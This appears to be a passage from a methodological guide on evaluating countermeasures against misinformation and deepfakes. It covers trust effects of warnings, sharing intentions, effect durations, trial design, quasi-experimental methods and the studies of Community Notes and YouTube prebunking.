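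People may lean towards doubt before any campaign reaches them. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations above false news, but they were better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. That leaves more room to raise belief in true news than to lower belief in false news. However, most of these experiments used falsehoods that fact-checkers had picked out. In three studies that collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, people were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing too much. The same countermeasure could therefore look needlessly alarming when tested on falsehoods picked by fact-checkers and useful when tested on automatically collected headlines.

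Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of headlines that went against their side, although political agreement made no significant difference to discernment. If a test draws its true items mostly from one party's favourite topics, partisanship could therefore look like an effect on trust.

Later experiments show that interventions don't always cause general doubt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five groups. The full briefing taught the persuasion strategies that false claims tend to use and added a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. Participants then rated their belief in 7 true claims and 13 AI-generated false ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups.

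Guo and colleagues also decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.3 standard deviations would count as "no change", and the results fell within that bound. This is better than reporting that a fall was not significant, because a small trial can miss a considerable fall in belief in true news. But the bound is wide, since the briefing's average effect on discernment was only 0.15 standard deviations. More people also dropped out of the briefings that taught the strategies (15%, compared with 8%), and those who stayed may have been more motivated.

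### Trust in authentic video

Warnings about deepfakes can have the side effect of making people dismiss genuine recordings. In two survey experiments, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that such warnings made voters more likely to think real political videos were fake.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that warning people about deepfakes can also weaken their belief in what a real video shows. They showed Americans a video of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe, either a real recording of an actor or a deepfake. Some participants first read a general reminder that deepfakes exist. On a scale from −3 to +3, the reminder lowered belief in the official's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 among people who saw the deepfake,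 and from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who saw the real video. It did not make either group more likely to call the video a fake, so the researchers would have missed this harm if they had asked only whether the video looked genuine. The groups had about 40 people each, so these effect sizes are rough.

Training that points to specific visual flaws may help people identify deepfake images without making them more sceptical of authentic ones. Brief tips had this effect in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025). The researchers suggest that a single short lesson is safer than repeated training, which led participants in another study to call more images synthetic. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a brief course taught by experts improved analysts' accuracy on real images,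 although several earlier courses had lowered it.

An evaluator can also test the harm directly by having a politician dismiss real footage as fake. In an experiment, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) compared such false deepfake claims with apologies, and asked participants to judge the politician's leadership ability and how much the video might have been manipulated.

### Fakes that people recognise

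A fake can also do damage when people know it is fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, another group read a warning that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake. They still gave the official an average guilt rating of 0.62, compared with −0.29 from people who watched a version with the confession drowned out by slot machine noise. The video influenced even people who said they believed the warning. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have been playing along with a fictional story.

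Michael Hameleers and colleagues tested deepfakes of politicians in an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches but thought less of the politicians anyway. Fact-checks lowered belief further without repairing the reputations. But *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fact-checks did reduce the reputational harm from fake scandal videos. The fact-checks in Hameleers's experiment were a success if judged by belief alone, but a candidate targeted by a deepfake would care more about the effect on reputation.

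### What people say they would share

Researchers often ask people whether they would share an item because that is much cheaper than observing whether they do. People's answers don't always track what they believe. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that prebunking made misinformation seem less credible to people by about a third of a standard deviation but had no significant effect on their intention to share it.

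Stated intentions may not match behaviour either. The prebunking video in the Twitter campaigns had improved people's sharing intentions in earlier experiments, but Roozenbeek and colleagues saw no meaningful change in what users posted. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of posted links led to unreliable sites, both in the group meant to see the video and in the control group.

This is weak evidence that the video failed. Suppose it made viewers post a tenth fewer unreliable links, and it reached 7.5% of the group. The group's rate would then fall by

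0.47% × 0.10 × 0.075 ≈ 0.0035 percentage points

Each group posted more than eight million links, but even if every link were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.0034 points. Links from the same user are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The trial therefore could not have reliably detected a useful effect.

There are good reasons to expect small effects on sharing, though. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that few users share misinformation, and many of those who do are acting out of partisanship or habit. A video can change only what the remaining sharers share while they still remember its lesson.

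Measures of sharing are also subject to a form of response bias. People who played the quiz *Spot the Troll* retweeted less over the following week, but Roozenbeek and colleagues note that the decline applied to all of the players' retweets. Evaluators therefore need to count shares of reliable content too. Someone who scrolls past a false cancer cure has not warned anyone about it. According to *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review, researchers should also distinguish ignoring a claim from checking, correcting or reporting it.

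### How long an effect lasts

Most countermeasures are useful only if their effects last until people encounter a fake. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that the effect of a single reminder to think about accuracy lasts between a few seconds and an hour, while the effects of games and quizzes last several days or weeks. Earlier work found that the effect of the emotional manipulation video faded within 48 hours, even on people's ability to recognise the technique.

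Suppose a video lowers belief in fakes by 6 points on the day people watch it, and the effect halves every two days. After a week the effect is 6 × 2^(−3.5), or about 0.5 points, and the average over the week is about 2.3 points. A platform that surveys people immediately after the video would report more than twice the week's average protection. Harm can fade too. The reputational damage in Hameleers's experiment had largely gone within a week, so the first day matters most for a deepfake released the night before a vote.

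If a countermeasure gives people a tool, they should later be tested without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real or fake and discussed them with a chatbot over a month. Accuracy rose by 21% in the sessions with the chatbot, but by the fourth week people's accuracy on new items without it was 15.3% lower than at the start. The drop is a before-after figure from a small group, so boredom or harder items might explain part of it. Still, the study shows that gains during assisted sessions are not evidence of lasting skill.

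### One outcome and a smallest useful effect

When a trial has many possible outcomes and measurement dates, at least one result will probably look good by luck. Roozenbeek and colleagues compared emotional language in retweets before and after their campaign, over periods ranging from one hour to the whole study. Different periods gave different significant effects, some in opposite directions, and the data were too noisy to reveal a real effect. A plan written before the trial should therefore name one primary outcome and specify the test items, the measurement date and the comparison group. For a prebunking video, the outcome might be d′ for new recordings, half of them genuine, one week after people watch it. Other outcomes can support or qualify the primary result but should not replace it.

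The plan should also state the smallest effect worth having, which depends on the cost and on how many people will meet a fake. Suppose a video costs 11 cents a view, as in the Twitter campaigns, and an election agency wants to show it to a million people. If 50,000 of them will meet a damaging fake while the effect lasts, and the agency would pay up to $50 to prevent one person from believing it, then

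cost = 1,000,000 × $0.11 = $110,000
false beliefs to prevent = 110,000 / 50 = 2,200
smallest useful effect = 2,200 / 50,000 = 4.4 percentage points

If 30% of people would otherwise believe the fake, and each participant judges one, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Detecting a fall of 2 percentage points would take about 8,000 in each group, but the agency would not buy the video for such a small gain.

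The plan also needs a limit on lost belief in true items. In the feed with 20 false items in 1,000, a fall of 4.4 points in F prevents about 0.9 false beliefs. If the agency counts one false belief as equal to ten doubted truths, the video is worth having only if H falls by less than 0.9 points. A trial that can rule out only losses of 5 points or more has not shown that the video meets that standard.

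The playbook experiment shows why researchers need to choose their primary outcome before a trial starts. Guo and colleagues had chosen the gap between average ratings of true and false claims. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not significant (p = 0.39 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). Their secondary measure, AUC, rose from 76% to 80%, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.047. A team that hadn't chosen a primary outcome could have led with the AUC result and announced that the briefing worked. Researchers who think AUC is the better measure, as Higham and colleagues do, need to name it as the primary outcome in advance.

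## Choosing the comparison: experiments and their substitutes

A plan that names one outcome and a smallest useful effect still needs a comparison group of people, posts or places whose results can stand in for what would have happened without the intervention. Evaluators should consider randomisation first, because each alternative requires readers to take more on trust. Randomisation is only the default, though, since a careful study comparing cases on either side of a cut-off can be more reliable than a trial that lost a third of one group.

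### Randomising people, posts or regions

In the autumn of 1924 the National League of Women Voters canvassed door to door and two million Boy Scouts reminded citizens to vote. Turnout rose in some states, but the political scientist Harold Gosnell wrote that nobody knew how much of the rise came from these efforts. Gerber and Green recount that Gosnell then paired up streets in Chicago and sent letters to one street in each pair. It is unclear how he chose which street. If he chose at random, the difference in turnout between the streets measures the effect of the letters, but if he picked the more promising street, it also reflects his judgement.

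Evaluators can randomise people, posts or regions, depending on how the measure reaches people. A platform can show a prebunking video to some users and not others, or label some posts and not others. Users may then assume that someone has checked the unlabelled posts, which would make the label look more effective than it is. A radio campaign reaches everyone in an area, so evaluators can only randomise it by region.

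Randomisation gives a fair comparison if the assignment really was random, the researchers can measure both groups equally well afterwards, and the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other. The first condition is easy to check, because the groups should be similar in age and past behaviour and about the size that chance predicts. If a fair coin divides 20,000 users into groups of 10,300 and 9,700, something has probably gone wrong, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. If the treatment was a video, for example, the software may have failed to record some of the users who closed it.

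For an outcome that each person either has or doesn't have, a rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs:

n per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

A trial needs about 16p(1 − p)/δ² users in each group, where p is the share of people with the outcome when there is no measure and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor of 16 is chosen so that the trial has an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the true difference is δ. If 20% of users share a false post and the platform wants to detect a fall of 1 percentage point, it needs 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01² = 25,600 users in each group. Detecting a fall of half a point would take four times as many users.

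Randomising whole towns takes more people, because residents of the same town resemble each other and hear the same local news. The evaluator multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people measured in each town and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns and not within them. Even a ρ of 0.01 makes a large difference to the example above.

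| People measured in each town | Multiplier | People needed per group | Towns needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25,600 | 25,600 |
| 50 | 1.49 | 38,144 | 763 |
| 500 | 5.99 | 153,344 | 307 |
| 10,000 | 100.99 | 2,585,344 | 259 |

The evaluator needs at least 25,600 × 0.01 = 256 towns per group, however many residents are measured in each town. A country with 26 regions, 13 in each group, could reliably detect only effects of about 4.4 points or more, even if it surveyed everyone. Pairing similar regions before randomising and adjusting for earlier results both help, but a randomised trial across a few regions will usually miss a small effect.

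### When users affect each other

On a social network, an intervention shown to one user can change what another user sees. This spillover can bias a trial in either direction.

Suppose 30% of users would pass on a certain fake. Watching a video lowers that share by 6 points. Users also receive fewer fakes when their friends have watched it, which lowers the share by another 4 points if all their friends have watched and by proportionally less if only some have. If the platform shows the video to a random half of its users, 22% of the video group (30 − 6 − 2) and 28% of the control group (30 − 2) pass on the fake, so the measured effect is 6 points. Showing the video to everyone would have lowered the share to 20%, an effect of 10 points.

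Displacement has the opposite effect and makes a trial overstate the benefit. Suppose a platform checks the identity of advertisers for half its users, and scam adverts fall from 100 to 40 per thousand users in that group. If the fraudsters spend half the money they saved on reaching the unchecked group, scam adverts there rise to 130 per thousand. The measured gap is 90, but checking every advertiser would remove only 60.

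One remedy is to randomise clusters of people who mostly talk to each other, though this requires a larger sample. Another is to vary the share of people who get the measure. If the platform shows the video to 80% of users in some towns and 20% in others, it can compare the people who weren't shown it in the two sets of towns. In the first example, 26.8% of these people would pass on the fake in the heavily covered towns and 29.2% in the others, and the difference shows the spillover.

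### Randomising who is encouraged

Evaluators often can't control who uses a countermeasure, such as a free media literacy course that anyone can take. But they can randomise who gets an invitation.

Say a platform invites 10,000 of 20,000 users to a course on deepfakes. Of those invited, 30% take it, and 5% of the others find it on their own. A month later 27.5% of the invited group and 30% of the uninvited group fall for a fake recording. Comparing people who took the course with people who didn't would bring back selection into awareness, so the evaluator compares everyone invited with everyone not invited, and then divides by the difference in take-up:

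effect of the course = (27.5 − 30) / (0.30 − 0.05) = −10 points

This is the effect on people who took the course because they were invited. It may differ for people who would have taken it anyway or would never take it.

The calculation is valid only if the invitation changes the outcome solely by getting people to take the course. An email headed "Could you spot a deepfake?" may make people more careful even if they ignore the course. A good check is to send the control group an email with the same heading and no course, much as the Amherst lottery trial used a plain reminder. Low take-up also makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.25 makes the standard error four times as large. The 95% interval here runs from about −5 to −15 points. In the Twitter prebunking campaigns, where perhaps 7.5% of the listed users could have seen a video, the same step would multiply the standard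 error by about 13.

### Why "we controlled for everything" is weak

The phone calls to voters in Iowa and Michigan, which raised turnout by about 0.4 points among the people reached, were a trial of this kind. Callers reached only 41.8% of the people on their randomly drawn list. Turnout across the whole list was less than 0.2 points higher than in the control group, and dividing that difference by 0.418 gives the effect of about 0.4 points.

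Arceneaux, Gerber and Green (2005), in *Comparing Experimental and Matching Methods Using a Large-Scale Voter Mobilization Experiment*, then analysed the same data as if it hadn't come from a randomised experiment. They compared the 25,043 people who had listened to the script with people who hadn't.

| Method | Estimated effect of a call on turnout |
|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | 0.4 points (95% interval −0.6 to 1.3) |
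| People reached against people not reached | 6.2 points |
| The same, controlling for recorded traits | 2.7 points |
| The same, with hundreds of combinations of those traits | 2.8 points |

The recorded traits included age, sex, household size, county, legislative district and whether the person had voted in 1998 and 2000. Past voting alone separated people with an 83% chance of voting in 2002 from people with a 20% chance. Controlling for all these traits removed about 60% of the error, but the estimate was still nearly seven times too high, and its small standard error would have made it look reliable.

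Matching did no better. In matching, a researcher pairs each treated person with an untreated person who has the same recorded traits and compares their outcomes. The control group was so large that more than 90% of the people reached had an exact match, but the matched estimates were still more than five times the experimental one.

The likely reason is that people who answer the phone and listen to a reminder about an election differ from people who don't. They are at home, haven't moved, and are willing to talk about voting. The voter file recorded none of this. One of the two phone banks tried fewer times to reach people, so those it reached were an even more select group, and matching wrongly made its calls look much more effective than the other's. When the researchers added people with unlisted numbers, whom nobody could have called, the estimate with controls rose from 2.7 to 4.4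 points, while the experimental estimate barely changed.

Arceneaux and colleagues stress that matching can work in other settings, but nobody could have told from the matched data alone that it had failed in this one. Reasonable adjustments can also give very different estimates. Gerber and Green list four published non-experimental analyses of US congressional campaigns, which put the cost of adding one vote to an incumbent's margin at $22, $68, $278 and $540.

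Researchers can control only for what they recorded. When a platform compares users who switched on a deepfake warning with similar users who left it off, it usually has less of the relevant information than these researchers had about voters. One check is to run the same comparison on an outcome from before the warning existed. If users who switched on the warning in June already shared fewer fakes in March than their matches did, the matching has failed.

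### Staggered rollouts

An organisation that plans to give an intervention to everyone may still be able to start in different places at different times. If it chooses the order at random, the places still waiting serve as a control group, and every place eventually gets the intervention. This suits a literacy programme that can train only 20 schools a month.

The comparison fails if the places with the worst problems start first, because regression to the mean will then make the programme look more effective than it is. It also fails if behaviour changes before the programme starts, as Meta's may have done in anticipation of Taiwan's law. The evaluator can check for both by looking at each place's results in the months just before the programme started there.

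When places adopt a measure at different times, using early adopters as the comparison for later ones can also make a helpful measure look harmful. For example, a measure starts in region A in year 1 and lowers belief in fakes by 2 points that year, then by a total of 6 points in year 2 as people get used to it. It starts in region B in year 2 and lowers belief by 2 points that year. A researcher who uses A as the comparison for B in year 2 sees belief fall by 4 points in A and 2 points in B, and wrongly concludes that the measure raised belief in B by 2 points. Some standard regressions make this comparison automatically. Comparing each place only with places that haven't started yet avoids the error.

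Laws can create a similar pattern without a lottery when duties begin on different dates for different products, though the dates are rarely random.

### Difference-in-differences

When nobody has randomised anything, the evaluator can compare the change in the treated group with the change in another group over the same period:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

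Take the platform whose prebunking video seemed to cut belief in a fake recording from 40% to 24%. If a similar platform without a video had run the same two tests and found that belief fell from 38% to 28%, then

effect = (24 − 40) − (28 − 38) = −16 + 10 = −6 points

The groups can start at different levels, but they must share a trend, meaning that the treated group would have changed as much as the comparison group without the measure. This assumption fails when something else affects only one group, like the heavy campaign spending in the Los Angeles district that got Votería.

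The assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend without the intervention can hold for percentages but fail for counts. Suppose monthly deepfake reports fall from 1,000 to 500 on a platform with labels and from 200 to 100 on a smaller one without them. The labels appear to have prevented 400 reports if the evaluator compares counts, and none if the evaluator compares percentages. Percentages usually make more sense when the groups start at very different levels, but the evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the result.

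Evaluators usually check a comparison group by plotting several periods before the measure began to see whether the groups moved together. They can also run a placebo test, repeating the analysis with a false start date or with a group that the measure can't have affected. Any apparent effect in this test comes from something other than the measure.

### Cut-offs

Some measures apply only above a threshold, and people or posts just above it should closely resemble those just below. A regression discontinuity design compares the two groups to estimate the measure's effect. For example, researchers compared Peruvian districts on either side of the poverty line that determined the fine for not voting.

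X has such a threshold in Community Notes, a feature that lets volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used the threshold to test whether notes led authors to delete their posts. They couldn't compare deletions before and after a note appeared because X's data showed whether an author had deleted a post but not when. The odds of deletion jumped by 94.3% at the threshold. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, that increase in odds would raise the share to about 18%. Researchers at the University of Rochester also found that public notes made authors more likely to delete their posts, and that faster notes led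 to faster deletions.

The design fails if people can deliberately push cases over the cut-off, or if some other rule uses the same cut-off. Warning signs include an unusual number of cases just above it and jumps there in things that the measure shouldn't affect. Chuai and colleagues found no jump in the share of posts that had become inaccessible for other reasons, nearly always because X had suspended the account, so suspensions don't explain the deletions. They also dropped notes that scored 0.39, because the scores they recalculated could differ slightly from the ones X had used. A cut-off study estimates the effect only near the cut-off, in this case for notes that volunteers found barely helpful enough.

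### Synthetic controls and interrupted time series

Sometimes no single untreated case resembles the treated one, but a weighted average of several does. In the synthetic control method, the evaluator chooses weights so that this average tracks the treated case before the measure began, then uses the same weights afterward to estimate what would have happened without the measure. Suppose a post is getting 50 reposts an hour when a note appears on it. Post A, which has no note, is getting 40, and post B, also without one, is getting 80. An average with three quarters of the weight on A and one quarter on B is also 50. Five hours later A gets 20 and B gets 40, so the weighted average is 25. If the noted post gets 13, the estimated reduction is 48%.

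A real application would match many earlier hours as well as the last one, because a mixture can match a single reading by luck. The method can't work if the treated case is more extreme than every candidate, since no average of smaller posts can match the most viral post of the week. To check the result, the evaluator applies the same procedure to cases that never got the measure. If gaps as large as 48% often appear there too, the estimate is weak evidence that the measure had an effect.

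When there is only one platform or country and no good mixture of others to compare it with, the last resort is an interrupted time series. The evaluator collects many readings from before the intervention, projects their level and trend forward, and compares the projection with what happened. Suppose complaints about deepfakes had been rising by 20 a month and stood at 1,000 in June, when a platform introduced labels. The projection for December is 1,120, but the platform gets 900, a shortfall of about 20%. A comparison series helps to remove the effects of events that influenced both series. If complaints about spam, which the labels don't affect, were 5% below their own projection, the December figure should be compared with 1,064, and the shortfall is about 15%.

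Comparing deepfake complaints with their earlier trend assumes that the trend would have continued without the intervention and that nothing else affected deepfake complaints in particular. With at least two years of monthly data, the evaluator can separate a seasonal dip from an effect. Rerunning the analysis with false start dates for the intervention shows how often a shortfall as large as the measured one appears without it.

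### What the studies of Community Notes measured

Studies of Community Notes show why an intervention's estimated effect depends on the comparison. The notes are context written by readers, not AI labels, although a note can point out that a video is fake. The studies have used several of these designs, and their headline results range from no reduction in engagement to a 61% reduction.

The volunteers began writing notes in a pilot in January 2021, but X didn't show them to all US users until 6 October 2022, and to the rest of the world until 11 December. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) used the pilot as its "before" period, when some posts already had notes rated helpful that the public couldn't see. It compared these posts, and posts with helpful notes after the launch, with posts that volunteers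 had called misleading but whose notes hadn't scored high enough to count as helpful.

After the US launch, posts with helpful notes got 35.5% fewer reposts relative to the comparison group (95% interval 11% to 53%). The two groups had moved in parallel before the launch, but the researchers also ran a placebo test on posts that volunteers had marked as not misleading. No public note appeared on those posts, yet their reposts fell by 39.5% relative to the same comparison group, so something other than the notes had produced that gap. When the researchers used the not-misleading posts as the comparison, the effect of the notes was no longer significant.

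The published coefficients imply 17% fewer reposts after the US launch, but the difference was not significant, with an interval from 41% fewer to 17% more. A comparison at the 0.40 threshold found no drop in total reposts either, with an interval from about 8% fewer to 48% more. The study therefore found no evidence that the launch reduced engagement, but it could not rule out a small reduction. It may also have missed some of the effect because deleted posts were not in the data. The researchers could retrieve only 83% of the posts with helpful notes.

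Unlike the rollout study, the 2026 study by Chuai and colleagues had repost counts for every minute of a post's first 36 hours, so it could compare the hours before and after each note appeared. The researchers matched posts that got a public note with similar posts that didn't, and assigned each post without a note the same "note time" as its match. From one to twelve hours after the note appeared, posts with notes got 61.2% fewer reposts than they would have otherwise. The reduction grew from 36% in the first hour to 67% in the twelfth. Reposts in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and a placebo group showed no extra drop. The result held even when the researchers allowed the trends to diverge by twice the largest gap seen before the notes.

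Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, built synthetic controls for posts that got a note and found 45.7% fewer reposts afterwards. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news*, used difference-in-differences and estimated the fall at almost half. Their evidence partly overlaps with the 2026 study, which the three researchers also worked on.

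Over a post's whole life the reductions are much smaller: 14.9% in the 2026 study and 11.4% in the synthetic-control study. The reason is that most notes arrive late. In the 2026 study, half of all notes took more than 18 hours to appear, while a typical post had collected half of its 36-hour reposts in about 6 hours. Roughly,

fall over the whole life = share of reposts still to come when the note appears × fall after the note

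For the 2026 study this gives 0.149 / 0.612 ≈ 0.24, and for the synthetic-control study 0.114 / 0.457 ≈ 0.25. The two studies used different methods and their estimates of how strongly people react to a note differ, but both imply that about three quarters of the sharing happens before the note appears.

The same arithmetic explains why the rollout study found no clear effect. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, estimated the effect separately for each month. In the first two months after the US launch, a note reduced later reposts by only about 25%, compared with 70% by the twenty-first month. If a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared, the total reduction in those two months would have been about 0.25 × 0.25, or 6%. The rollout study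 could not have detected an effect that small, because its interval ran from a 41% reduction to a 17% increase.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much did reposts fall once a note was public? | 46% to 61% |
| How much did they fall over the post's whole life? | 11% to 15% |
| How much did views fall over the post's whole life? | about 6% |
| Did engagement with misleading posts fall when X launched the feature? | no detectable change |

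A company would probably put the first row in a press release. Someone concerned with how many people see a falsehood needs the third row, which comes from the synthetic-control study. It is the smallest estimate because people see far more posts than they repost. Estimates for fact-check labels differ in a similar way. According to figures cited by Chuai and colleagues, Meta's internal data suggested that labels on false election posts cut total sharing by about 8%. The company also claimed that labelling false content and showing it to fewer people cut later sharing by about 80%. The second figure is larger partly because it includes the effect of reduced visibility and partly because it counts only sharing after Meta acted.

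None of these figures covers the false posts that never get a public note. In the earlier version of the 2026 study, only about 10% of the notes volunteers wrote became public. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, sampled high-engagement false posts made during two hurricanes in 2024 and found notes on only 10% of them. If notes appear on 10% of false posts and cut reposts of those posts by 15%, they cut reposts of all false posts by about 1.5%. To measure this overall effect directly, researchers would need to sample false posts regardless of whether volunteers had noticed them.

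There are reasons to doubt the larger estimates too. A note often becomes public when many volunteers have just turned up to rate it, perhaps because a newspaper has debunked the claim. That article would also discourage sharing, and the matched posts might not have had one. Spillover could also bias the estimates. A note on one copy of a fake may stop people sharing other copies, which would hide some of the effect, or users may switch to a copy without a note, which would exaggerate it.

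How quickly notes appear matters more than any of these doubts. In a simulation, Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes appearing two hours after each post would have cut total reposts by 52%, but that notes appearing after more than 24 hours would have had no significant effect. So a platform could do more good by halving its delay than by making its notes more persuasive.

### Live platforms and simulated feeds

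X could settle much of this by randomising which notes it shows and how soon. In small tests X ran during the pilot, users were less likely to repost or like misleading posts when they saw a note. Outside researchers can't run such tests on X, so they use substitutes. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the main kinds of social media experiment, using a warning label on false posts as its example. Its ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but the trade-offs are easy to see.

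| Where researchers test the label | What they gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Survey with pictures of posts | Exact control at low cost | Real sharing, since people only say what they would do |
| Mock feed | Clicks and shares they can observe | Friends, reputations and ordinary habits |
| Simulated users | Tests on a whole network without risk to anyone | Real people, so the result depends on how the software models them |
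| Their own posts or adverts on a closed platform | Real users in their usual feeds | Control over who sees each version, and often consent |
| Browser add-on | Real feeds that researchers can relabel, reorder or filter | Users who won't install it, and any control over which posts the platform sends |
| Experiment run by the platform | Full control and millions of users | Independence, since the company decides what to test |
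| Open platform such as Bluesky | A live network and no need for the company's permission | Users who stay on the closed platforms |

Mock feeds are useful for choosing between versions of an intervention. A team with ten wordings for a label can quickly find out which ones people notice and understand. It is harder to estimate the size of the effect, because people in a mock feed know they are in a study and have no friends there to impress or mislead.

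Even the direction of an effect can change outside the laboratory. Gerber and Green describe an experiment in which people watched mock newscasts in a room furnished like a living room. Attack adverts made them less likely to say they would vote. At home, the same adverts might prompt viewers to look up the claims and become more interested in the election. Likewise, a warning label might put people off a video in a mock feed but prompt them to look for it in real life.

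Tests on closed platforms can end up comparing different kinds of people, even when researchers assign posts at random. When researchers buy adverts or post from their own accounts, the platform's software decides who sees them. It may show the labelled version to older users and the unlabelled one to younger users because each version gets more clicks from that group. Twitter also changed the audience in the prebunking campaigns, replacing most of the listed users with other people.

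Experiments that a company runs with academics avoid this problem. During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside researchers to change how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for some users and measure the effect on those users' political attitudes. But such partnerships are rare, the company's staff carry out the changes, and other researchers can't repeat the experiment unless the company agrees.

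On open platforms, outsiders can build parts of the service. Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, lets anyone offer a feed with its own ranking, an alternative app, or a labelling service that users can subscribe to. A researcher could run a labelling service and randomise which subscribers see a label on which posts, while the subscribers read real posts from people they follow. The researcher doesn't need the company's permission, and users can consent by signing up.

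The people who sign up are likely to be more interested in misinformation than most users, and spillover remains because they will see labels alongside replies from friends who don't see the labels. Recruiting enough people is a harder problem. Detecting a fall from 20% to 19% in the share of users who pass on a false post would take about 51,200 subscribers. With 2,000, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more.

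## Evaluating prebunking

A prebunk can warn people about one expected falsehood or train them to spot a technique that many falsehoods share. An evaluator needs different evidence for each.

Before an election, an agency might warn voters that a fake video of a candidate withdrawing could circulate, as one did in Ireland. To test the warning, it could randomise who gets it, show participants the fake a few days later and ask whether they believe it. It should also show some people a genuine withdrawal, because the warning may lead voters to dismiss a real one. And it should question people who got the warning but never saw the fake, because the warning also spreads the story. Suppose one voter in ten would see the fake, and the warning lowers belief among them by 10 points, a gain of 1 point across the electorate. If the warning also raises belief that the candidate has withdrawn by 1 point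 among the other nine in ten, the net gain is only 0.1 points.

Warning people about a specific false claim helps only if someone predicts the right claim. Training people to recognize a manipulation technique avoids that problem, but it works only if the technique is more common in false content than in true content. Guo and colleagues found that about 65% of 214,646 fact-checked claims appealed to authority and about 65% appealed to emotion. But fact-checkers had rated only about 4% of those claims true, so the collection can't show how often accurate news uses the same appeals. Suppose 65% of false posts and 30% of true posts appeal to emotion. In a feed with 20 false items in 1,000, someone who distrusts every emotional post rejects 13 false items and 294 true ones. A fair test of training therefore uses claims that participants didn't see during the training, including true ones that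 use the technique and false ones that don't.

### One question on YouTube

The best-known field test of technique training ran on YouTube. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five animated videos of about 90 seconds each (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Each video warns viewers about a manipulation technique, explains it and gives a harmless example, such as a scene from a cartoon series.

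They began with online experiments. In the first five, 5,416 Americans were randomly assigned to watch either one of the videos or a video about freezer burn. Each then rated ten invented social media posts, about half of which used the technique and the rest of which were neutral versions. The table shows how much the videos improved people's ability to tell the two kinds apart, in standard deviations.

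| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

People learned what the videos taught, but what they said they would share improved only a third as much. The sharing gains for incoherence and scapegoating were not statistically significant, and neither was the trustworthiness gain for scapegoating.

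The researchers then ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as YouTube adverts, which reached about 5.4 million American adults over 15 days. Of these, 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one question about a headline. One headline claimed that people had to choose between better schools and action on street crime, and viewers chose the technique it used from four options. The typical viewer answered 18.4 hours after the video. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from people who had not seen a video.

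They report the difference as Cohen's h, which compares two shares:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that answered correctly. The overall h was 0.09, with 0.13 for false dichotomies and 0.05 for emotional language. An h of 0.09 is a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points when about half of people answer correctly, and less when the question is very easy or very hard. Before the study, the researchers set 0.10 as the smallest effect they would consider interesting.

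Even this small difference may not all come from the video. The question went to a random selection of viewers, but Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the control group as users who met the same selection criteria and matched the viewers' demographics. Matching overstated the effect of phone calls to voters several times over. Anyone could skip the advert, and only about 18% of those it reached watched for 30 seconds. They may be more patient or more interested in the subject than the average member of the control group. Viewers who got the question could also choose whether to answer, and only about 4% did.

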